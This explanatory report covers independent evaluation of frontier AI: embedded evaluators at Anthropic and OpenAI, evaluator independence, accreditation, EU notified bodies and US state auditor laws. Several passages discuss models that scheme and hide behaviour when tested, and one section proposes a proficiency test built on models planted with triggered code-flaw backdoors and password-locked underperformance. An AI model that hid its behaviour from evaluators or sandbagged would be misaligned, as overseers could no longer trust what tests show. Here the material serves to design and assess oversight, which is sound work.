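| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Direct contact with staff intended | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, and METR may criticise redactions | Unsettled in September | Redactions for confidentiality, and limits on using interviews |
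| Duration | No fixed term announced | Investment planned over five years | Four months |

In every case the developer chose its evaluator. Payment is less clear at OpenAI. Stan Ventures, a marketing blog, reports that OpenAI's general policy is to give outside assessors either money or subsidised computing, which OpenAI says never depends on the result. METR, by contrast, refuses company money.

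Several researchers objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams too. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as it discloses.)

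OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to its most sensitive tools and models. A four-month stay is a large improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood Research had on site after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not amount to employee-level access. The requirement to report unplanned conversations with employees to management supports that conclusion.

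Terms also improved from one project to the next. In an earlier project, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site, received a 61-page report and let the public see a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo later gained the right to explain the effect of redactions, but OpenAI granted it by agreement and could leave it out of the next agreement.

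### Staff interviews and the three dismissals

Interviews matter because engineers can tell an evaluator things that nobody wrote down, such as which test the team abandoned or which result surprised everyone. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness about the limits of access.

A dispute at OpenAI in early October showed why employees may be reluctant to talk. The company had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

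Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

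OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside groups. OpenAI did not publish the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

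The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss an employee who mishandles secrets and to keep quiet about the dismissal. The three researchers may also be truthful about what OpenAI told them without knowing everything its investigators found.

Whoever is right, an employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong does not know what to avoid, so the safest course in interviews is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule about what staff may share with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Apollo's terms do not offer that reassurance, since under them unapproved staff cannot speak to evaluators in substance without OpenAI's knowledge.

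### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo says such compromises are worth accepting because outsiders who test only the finished model will miss the dangers it worries about most. The main one is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because a model may hide its scheming when it recognises a test.

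Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with good access to the finished model could test whether strong attempts bring out subversion, but someone has to read the training records to find out whether training rewarded it, and the company's logs to find out whether models attempted it during internal use.

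Internal use is also where harm may come first, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

An independent evaluator can also make a developer's safety claims easier to trust. Developers usually cannot publish the records that would prove their training was sound, but Apollo Research points out that an independent group can read them in confidence and report only its conclusion. Apollo accepts that outsiders will never know a training run as well as the people who built it, but argues that a specialist group can learn what scheming looks like at several companies. This requires outside assessment to become the norm rather than a favour from one cooperative developer.

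Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does the work it recommends. The argument is still sound, and it makes independence more pressing. The more an evaluator depends on a company's internal records, the more the company can hurt it by withdrawing them. A group whose research depends on unreleased models and training logs could lose most of its work if a developer dislikes its report, while a group that tests released models loses little because it can buy access like any customer.

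METR's record is some evidence against the fear that evaluators will be lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to a staff survey's small sample and wording, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access of any evaluator. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August risk report.

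This shows that one evaluator could criticise one company sharply and be welcomed back. But METR may be a special case. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could have survived losing Anthropic's cooperation. The review also criticised reasoning in a report and did not delay a product. Nobody outside the companies knows how many evaluators softened a finding, or how many critical groups were never invited.

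David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money does not answer this objection, because an evaluator's staff can still share a donor, a former employer or friends with a developer's staff. But few people understand AI models well, and many of them have worked together, so an evaluator with no connections to the industry might also have little experience of it.

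### Pooled funding, public appointment and access by law

Under **pooled funding**, developers, and perhaps governments, would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. The fund could be large without heavily burdening developers. The revenue figures given earlier for Anthropic and OpenAI total roughly $118 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $118 million a year, more than the $71 million that METR raised in half a year.

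A shared fund keeps an evaluator's income from depending on whether it pleases any one company, but only if the company does not decide who receives the money. If each developer can still pick its evaluator and charge the fund, lenient evaluators will still get more work. The companies might also influence the fund together, since they share an interest in undemanding tests. Fixed contributions and a board with a majority from outside the industry would reduce that risk. Philanthropy, which funds groups like METR, avoids relying on the companies for money, but donors can withdraw their support.

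Under **public appointment**, a public body would choose the evaluator, either by lot, as in Gujarat, or by matching skills to the risk. Stein and colleagues favoured appointment for critical tests. Drawing lots is simpler than matching skills and harder to influence, but it needs several evaluators of similar competence. If only two groups can assess a training run for signs of scheming, and one of them has just left a contract with the developer, the lottery would have only one eligible candidate.

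The appointing body could start with rules that work even when there are few candidates. It could bar evaluators that do other substantial business with the developer, limit how many years in a row an evaluator may serve, and let the developer object to a candidate only for stated reasons, such as a security risk. Even with these rules, a government that wants its own companies to lead might not choose the strictest evaluator. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and the same objection would apply to a single public appointer. The choice could instead go to an insurer that would have to pay if the evaluator missed a danger.

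**Access secured by law** would change the evaluator's position most, because the developer could no longer end an awkward inquiry by revoking access. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most serious flaw is that bank examiners work for the state and enter under powers the bank cannot withdraw, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

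A statute could require private interviews, forbid companies to punish employees for answering evaluators truthfully, and set a publication deadline. It could also replace company-by-company bargaining over redactions with one list of protected categories, and let a judge or a security-cleared official settle disputes about what the list covers. Without someone to settle those disputes, a legal right to publish might achieve little, because the developer could claim that the most damaging evidence was also the most confidential.

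European law already contains parts of this. The Commission can evaluate models under Article 92 of the AI Act and has publicly funded technical help, which on paper answers four of the five questions well. But publication is left largely to the Commission, and a power to investigate one model does not provide a team that works alongside a developer through months of training.

Deep access by agreement is worth keeping because people who cooperate willingly may share information that the law cannot compel. An engineer who trusts an evaluator may mention a problem the evaluator would not have known to ask about. A company that resents an inspection can answer every question correctly without volunteering anything more. This access should be kept only if the evaluator has some right to remain when its relationship with the company deteriorates.

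Some tests need less strict answers to the five questions than others. A developer could reasonably choose and pay the evaluator for a routine benchmark if the evaluator publishes its procedure and others can repeat the run. The Gujarat result is most relevant when a finding would be damaging to the developer and hard for anyone else to verify, such as whether a model is scheming. For that work, payment from a pool, appointment by someone other than the developer, and a legal right of access support one another. Even an evaluator that the public pays and appoints learns little if the developer can deny it access. Full access also leaves the evaluator with a reason to be lenient if the developer decides whether to rehire it.

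## Accrediting evaluators for competence

An evaluator that no developer chose or paid can still be bad at the work. It may know too little chemistry to grade an answer about nerve agents, or fail to notice that its software cut the model's replies short. In accreditation, an accreditor, usually a national body, checks the evaluator's competence.

### How an evaluator becomes accredited

Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation for a routine test in which it sends a chatbot 2,000 harmful requests and counts the refusals. It first defines the scope of the accreditation, which might be measuring the refusal rate of text chatbots in English and French by one written procedure. If the laboratory later tests an AI agent in Farsi, it cannot present the result as accredited, because that test is outside the scope.

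The accreditor then compares the laboratory with a general written standard. It covers whether staff are trained, whether the laboratory knows how uncertain its results are, and whether anyone could pressure it to change them. Assessors, including someone who knows this type of test, read the laboratory's documents and visit. They might give a new employee ten borderline answers to grade, watch a run, and trace one reported percentage back through the logs to the chatbot's replies. If the numbers don't match, the laboratory has to find the cause and correct it. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation.

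A visit can show that a laboratory is organised to get right answers, but a proficiency test checks whether it does. An organiser sends the same samples to several laboratories and compares their results with an answer it already knows. For example, a water laboratory might receive a bottle to which the organiser has added a measured amount of lead. For the refusal test, the samples could be 500 recorded replies that a panel of experts has already sorted. Some should open with a warning and then give the harmful information, because the automated grader often misclassified such replies in the international network's second exercise.

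Accreditors continue to monitor laboratories after approving them. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, an accreditation cycle can last five years, with an assessment at least every two years. The accreditor can also investigate complaints and can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can no longer call its results accredited, but it may continue testing unless a law or a client requires accreditation.

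### What the ISO standards cover

Four international standards are most relevant to AI evaluators.

| Standard | Who it covers | What they do | Possible use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Produce results by stated methods | Running a benchmark or a refusal test |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine something and judge whether it meets requirements | Examining a developer's safeguards or a test environment |
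| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Decide whether a product, process or service meets requirements, and certify it | Certifying one version of a chatbot against a published standard |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Check a company's procedures against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001 | Checking that a developer assigns and reviews responsibility for risks |

The inspection standard leaves the most room for professional judgement, which inspectors may use to decide whether something meets a general requirement. It could suit an expert review of a developer's safeguards better than the laboratory standard. The standard for auditing AI management systems is the only one of the four written for AI, but it applies to the company, which could have excellent procedures for reviewing risk and still build a dangerous model.

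Evaluators sometimes cite these standards without holding accreditation. TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, announced a partnership with the testing company QuantPi, whose platform measures an AI system's performance with stated confidence limits and needs no access to the system's internal workings. QuantPi runs the platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, a description a company can give itself without the outside check that accreditation requires. According to the announcement, few established procedures yield AI test results that a certifier can use.

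None of the four standards covers how to decide whether to worry about a lone novice or an organised team when evaluating a frontier model (one of the most capable models), how to convert a score into a chance of real harm, or how much harm is acceptable. They only partly cover elicitation. The laboratory standard requires a laboratory to validate any method it invents, but validation needs something to compare the result with, and nobody has a reference model whose true ability to help make a biological weapon is known. Even if a laboratory recorded every prompt it tried, nobody might know whether it had tried hard enough.

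The laboratory standard also has a gap on containment. Its rules on premises protect test results from the surroundings, for instance by keeping a room at a steady temperature, but in the hacking tests of 2026, other people's computers needed protection from the models.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a more formal system for approving AI assessors. Member states designate the notified bodies that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The rules appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

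Each member state names a notifying authority, which may have the national accreditation body examine applicants. An applicant states which types of AI system it can assess, and the authority describes that scope with codes from the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIV*, a list that the EU added to the Act in 2026. The applicant also submits an accreditation certificate if it has one. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to the designation of an applicant with a certificate, or two months if the applicant relies on other documents to prove its competence.

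A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. It may not do consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Accenture, which helps businesses adopt Claude, would probably struggle to meet these conditions when assessing a product built on Claude. But companies can choose any suitable notified body to assess them, so these bodies still have a commercial reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

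A notified body may subcontract specific tasks if the company under assessment agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, which must inform its notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. The notified body's own staff must also have enough expertise to judge the subcontractor's work, so a body without any machine-learning specialists could not lawfully subcontract all the tests and issue a certificate based on the results.

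The AI Act requires few AI systems to be assessed by a notified body. These are some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices when the laws for those products require an outside assessor. The bodies that already assess those products can also assess the AI, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. If a biometric system that needs outside assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

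Under the EU AI Act, no general-purpose model needs assessment by a notified body, however dangerous the model is. The Act can therefore require a designated assessor for a face-recognition system at a stadium but not for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, which partly fills this gap.

Certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew a certificate after a new assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. If a member state withdraws a notified body's designation, the certificates that body properly issued can stay valid for nine months, provided the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another body takes responsibility for them. The Commission can withdraw a designation itself if the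 member state fails to act.

Probably very few bodies, if any, had been designated by late 2026. In March DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric systems used for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits. DEKRA called itself "authorized" to assess them. But accreditation supports an application for designation, and a body can act as a notified body only after a member state has notified it and the period for objections has passed.

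Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, said in 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If this is right, no country could have designated anyone under the AI Act by the end of 2026. Team-NB's members want a quick and simple procedure, so they have a reason to stress the delay. The European Commission's *Article 35* page says the Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and keep it up to date, so any earlier designations will appear on that list.

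After Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law in July 2026, TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* also called for much faster accreditation and notification. The association, which represents German testing companies, wants authorities to extend existing approvals to cover AI instead of making its members start again. This would save time, but a body that knows lifts or pressure vessels well may know little about machine learning. The authorities would have to examine its competence in machine learning as they would a new applicant's.

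The delay matters because, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponed high-risk rules will apply on schedule even if the official standards are not ready. Late standards would send more providers of biometric systems to notified bodies when there may be few such bodies. The rules exempt systems on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption should shorten the queue for notified bodies, but it also rewards companies for selling early.

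### The argument that accreditation is premature

There is a good argument that it is too early to accredit evaluators for the gravest AI risks. Accreditation shows that an evaluator can carry out a method competently, which is useful only if the method measures the danger. Evaluators have not yet settled how to measure whether a model would help build a biological weapon or is secretly working against its developer. An accreditor must therefore either choose a method before anyone knows which is best or judge evaluators mainly by their records.

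If an accreditor chooses a test method, it may keep a weak one in use. Suppose it approved a refusal test that sent each harmful request only once, and attackers then learned to wear a model down over long conversations. An accredited laboratory would already hold a valuable approval for the old test and would need time and money to add a new test. A competitor with a better test might lose clients because its results lacked the accreditor's mark.

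An accreditor that concentrates on records will favour organisations that are good at keeping them. A laboratory could have run SWE-bench Verified exactly as written, logged every step and still marked correct code as wrong. METR's most useful step in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol was to distrust all three figures that its procedure could produce. An assessor who checked only whether METR had followed its usual rule might have accepted the lowest figure.

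Paperwork is also a greater burden on small groups. A large certifier already has staff who write quality manuals, but a group of eight biologists would have to take someone off testing to write one. Clients might then hire the certifier for work that the biologists would do better.

An accreditor could keep the scope narrow by approving a laboratory to run a fixed test, preserve the logs and report the uncertainty, but not to judge whether a model is safe. For example, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, has a rule with a limited subject. Its Regulation 10, adopted in 2023, covers AI systems that process personal data and makes high-risk uses depend on audit and certification requirements set by the centre's data protection commissioner. Accreditation to certify systems under such a rule would be evidence of competence to check how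 they handle personal data, but not of competence to test a model's knowledge of virology.

A narrow scope of accreditation works only if readers notice it. A developer can truthfully announce that an "accredited laboratory" tested its model, and many people will assume the accreditation covered the most worrying part. Any report that uses the accreditor's mark should therefore list the conclusions outside the scope as prominently as those within it.

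An approval scheme can also cover people and processes before methods. The British government favoured this order in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside checks on AI systems. The roadmap treated professional certification as a more promising first step than accrediting firms, because standards for the work were immature. It proposed an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for practitioners. Singapore's 2024 governance framework for generative AI similarly proposed building a pool of qualified outside testers, and suggested that an accreditation mechanism could eventually check their independence and competence.

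Certifying people rather than methods is better for work that depends on judgement, because a good biologist remains useful when the test changes. But an exam for AI evaluators has the same problem as an accredited method if nobody agrees on the right answers. It could test statistics, experimental design, security and knowledge of earlier failures with some confidence, but it could not show that a candidate would recognise a scheming model.

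Accreditors already use a related solution called flexible scope. They examine how a laboratory develops and validates its methods, then let it change them within set limits without asking each time. An AI testing laboratory could then add new attack prompts every month, as long as it recorded why it added them and checked that they worked. This addresses much of the worry about freezing methods, but it is still difficult to validate a test without a known answer.

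A third reply is to shorten renewal periods. A five-year accreditation granted in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would run until October 2027. The laboratory would have had surveillance visits in the meantime, but its basic approval would be older than nearly every model it tested. A yearly renewal, with an extra check when models gain a major new ability, would suit AI better. However, each renewal needs assessors who understand the work. The field is so small that they would often have to stop testing models to assess laboratories, and they might be assessing a former or future employer.

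Certification companies are more optimistic about outside testing. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* presents a joint paper with TÜV AI.Lab that calls for independent tests of frontier AI, more testing expertise and a binding international framework. TÜV-Verband's members would gain business from mandatory tests. The call for more expertise still fits the argument that accreditation is premature, since somebody has to develop the methods before an accreditor can check who uses them well.

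Accreditation also matters less where the law does not use it. In most such places, an accredited evaluator would attract work only if clients, insurers or investors valued the accreditation. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

The replies justify accrediting laboratories now for routine tests, record-keeping and the secure handling of models, but not requiring accreditation of every group that studies the gravest risks, because this would exclude people who might invent better methods. A public body could require an accredited laboratory for a standard refusal test. When it needs a model tested for signs of scheming, it could instead choose evaluators by examining their earlier work and giving them a difficult proficiency test.

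### A proficiency test with planted behaviour

In a proficiency test for scheming or other hidden behaviour, the samples would be models that the organiser had altered. Suppose the organiser makes 20 copies of an openly available model. It trains five to write code with a security flaw whenever the user claims to work for a particular fictional railway. It trains another five to do badly at school chemistry unless the prompt contains a password, to imitate a model that hides its abilities during a test. It gives the other ten a similar amount of harmless training, so that evaluators can't pick out the altered models by looking for signs of recent training. Before sending out the models, the organiser confirms that the planted behaviours appear when triggered and that the clean copies lack them.

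A laboratory receives the 20 models in random order, with white-box access and three weeks to examine them. It does not know how many have a planted behaviour or what the behaviours are. For each model, it must report whether there is a planted behaviour and, if so, what triggers it and which prompts the organiser can use to reproduce it. To pass, the laboratory must identify at least eight of the ten altered models and wrongly flag at most one of the ten unaltered ones.

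Without the limit on false accusations, a laboratory could find every altered model by calling all 20 suspicious. A laboratory that tossed a coin for each model would have about one chance in 1,700 of passing, even if the organiser did not ask for the triggers.

Chance still affects the result for laboratories with some skill. Suppose a good laboratory finds 90% of such behaviours, a weak one finds 60%, and each wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the results for different models are independent, the good laboratory has about an 85% chance of passing and the weak one about 15%. Requiring two passes in separate rounds would reduce the weak laboratory's chance to about 2%, but also the good laboratory's to 72%. Even finding all ten does not prove that a laboratory would find nearly every such behaviour, since a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 74% (a one-sided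 95% bound).

Anthropic tried a smaller version of this idea in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the result is a reason for the organiser to state what access each laboratory had, because a pass with white-box access is weak evidence of what the same laboratory would find through an ordinary interface.

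A pass would be good evidence that a laboratory can find behaviours like the planted ones, given the same access and time and a strong reason to look. It would not show that the laboratory is independent, that it can judge how dangerous a behaviour is, or that it works as hard on an ordinary job. The organiser could check the last point by having a cooperative developer send an altered model as if it were a normal commission. The organiser would also need to plant new behaviours for every round, because laboratories would soon learn to look for those used before.

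The hardest problem is that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that matter. The organiser creates them by briefly training a model on a narrow task, so they may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually over a long training run. A capable model might also hide its behaviour in ways the organiser did not think to imitate.

The difference could greatly change what a clean report means. Suppose one new model in ten hides a dangerous behaviour, and the laboratory wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If it finds 90% of real cases, as it did with the planted ones, a clean report reduces the chance of a hidden danger from 10% to about 1.2%. If it finds only 30% of real cases, the chance falls only to about 7.6%. A regulator cannot learn from the proficiency test which of these figures is closer to the truth. Better evidence would come from checking laboratories' past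 clean reports whenever someone finds a hidden behaviour in a released model, and counting how many such behaviours the laboratories had missed.

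## Letting licensed private bodies verify safety

A public body can use accreditation to identify competent evaluators, but someone still has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Under central certification, the public body would decide. The main alternative would give much of the decision to private firms. The state would set the outcomes it wants, license private bodies to judge whether companies achieve them, and let those bodies compete for the companies' business. American lawmakers call such a body an independent verification organisation, or IVO. This is closer to transferring authority than delegating it, because officials would mostly judge the verifiers rather than the models.

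### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this idea a regulatory market. Suppose a government worries about software that screens loan applications. It first sets a required outcome, such as that lenders may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants from any group. Firms that want to act as private regulators then apply for licences by showing how their methods would achieve this outcome. Every lender that uses such software must buy supervision from a licensed regulator but may choose which one.

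Each regulator writes its own detailed rules and enforces them on its clients. One might send in mock applications every week, while a rival might inspect the lenders' records. The government measures the outcome itself. If one regulator's clients reject 6% of qualified applicants, the government can penalise that regulator or withdraw its licence. If it withdraws the licence, the clients have to find another regulator.

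The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would again license competing private bodies, but a developer could release a model without joining one. According to the summary in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer that met one body's standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Unlike the lender in the first scheme, which must buy supervision, a developer would choose to buy it for protection from lawsuits. Ball's scheme therefore attracts developers only if courts might otherwise hold them liable, and it reduces the pressure lawsuits put on them to be careful.

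### Three premises

The case for both schemes assumes that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough, that competition improves oversight methods, and that the state can detect and punish a lax licensee.

The case for licensing private verifiers rests partly on speed. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI paper that criticises the model, summarises the reasoning fairly: legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and rules fixed in advance fall behind the technology. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late, which supports this argument. But officials still have to decide whose methods deserve a licence, and an official who could not write a good test for biological weapons may struggle to tell which of two applicants has written one. Even so, judging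 an applicant's plan should take fewer people than writing and updating one.

Competition among verifiers would improve what developers pay them for. Developers want assessments that are quick, cheap and discreet, so verifiers would probably build better testing software and find ways to work without copying developers' secrets. Thoroughness is harder to sell because it protects people other than the customers. The market for verifying the most advanced models would also be small, and a verifier with three clients would lose a third of its business if one left.

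How easily the government can **detect** a lax verifier depends on the kind of harm. In the lending example, officials could find out within months that a regulator was lax. Suppose instead that the state wants each new model to have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a lax verifier clears ten models a year that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance. If the risks are independent, the lax verifier has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe. A careful verifier whose models all met the limit would have at least a 98% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from twenty years without a catastrophe about which kind of verifier it had licensed.

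This is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, because a regulatory market relies on the government to measure outcomes. The government could examine near misses or inspect the verifiers' work instead, but it would then need more technical staff, which the scheme was supposed to avoid.

### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began close to Ball's proposal but became law in a much weaker form. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the bill's versions. Under the 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously. Designated organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting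 their requirements.

Certification would have given the developer protection in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

By June 2026 that presumption was gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check AI systems against minimum standards based on state law, and IVOs would apply advanced standards to systems that went substantially beyond the minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI.

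The legislature then dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it passed the final version 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

### What SB 813 now provides

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for a particular expertise. The auditor must have shown that it can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods for doing so. Universities, non-profits and companies can apply.

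An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it intends to use, and provide documents that let the agency check its claims. Before designating an applicant, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks, has people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

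The conflict rules allow a company to pay the IVO that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO may not rely on the company for its operations or management, and the company may not control the IVO's conclusions. The law does not stop the company from choosing its IVO. An IVO can therefore follow the payment rule and still hope for another contract, an incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed.

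The agency publishes the criteria, convenes working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and writes the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Those procedures must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list omits harm caused by a model the IVO approved, although the agency could treat such harm as a sign of incompetence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, starting no sooner than twelve months after designation.

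A favourable finding has little legal effect. No company needs one to develop, deploy or operate a model, and it is not an endorsement by the state. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This applies whatever the audit found, so a developer could present a favourable audit as evidence of care, and a victim could present one that warned of a danger the developer ignored. The courts may first have to decide which standards count, because the final law does not clearly require the agency to write any for models.

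California has therefore created the private verifiers for a regulatory market, but not the rest of it. The state has not defined the outcome verifiers should secure, and it does not require anyone to buy their services. Designation under SB 813 is closer to accreditation than to licensing, because an auditor can work without it.

The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The statute gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and procedures. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order moving that deadline up to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). In the order, he also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including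 placing IVOs inside frontier developers and building a government-verified "kill switch" for their models.

### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A research group that tests a model's knowledge of virology would probably not need to register.

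Mondaq describes stricter independence rules than those in SB 813. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone who held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must state the audit's limitations and the remedies for any deficiencies. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration is closer to a licence than IVO designation is, because an auditor needs it to do the work and can lose it. However, an auditor registers mainly by supplying information and does not have to pass a competence test.

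Under the executive order, the agency must open the register in 2027. Mondaq gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

These laws regulate auditors before creating much demand for audits. The legislature had repeatedly considered requiring audits first. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the legislature removed the requirement. Business groups that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for audits and auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took such remarks to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may conduct audits. If so, SB 813 and AB 1405 may make it easier to pass audit requirements later. One such requirement soon followed in SB 1119, which Newsom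 signed on 10 September and which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois began by creating demand for auditors. Its SB 315 requires developers of large foundation models with annual gross revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

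The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where and why the developer departed from the requirements, and how good the developer's internal controls are. The report must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report itself.

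An audit under SB 315 mainly checks compliance, not whether the framework is good enough. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI. Until they do, auditors may reach different conclusions about the same developer while all claiming to follow accepted practice.

Connecticut is closer to the original IVO idea. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the state's 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot that lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

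### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

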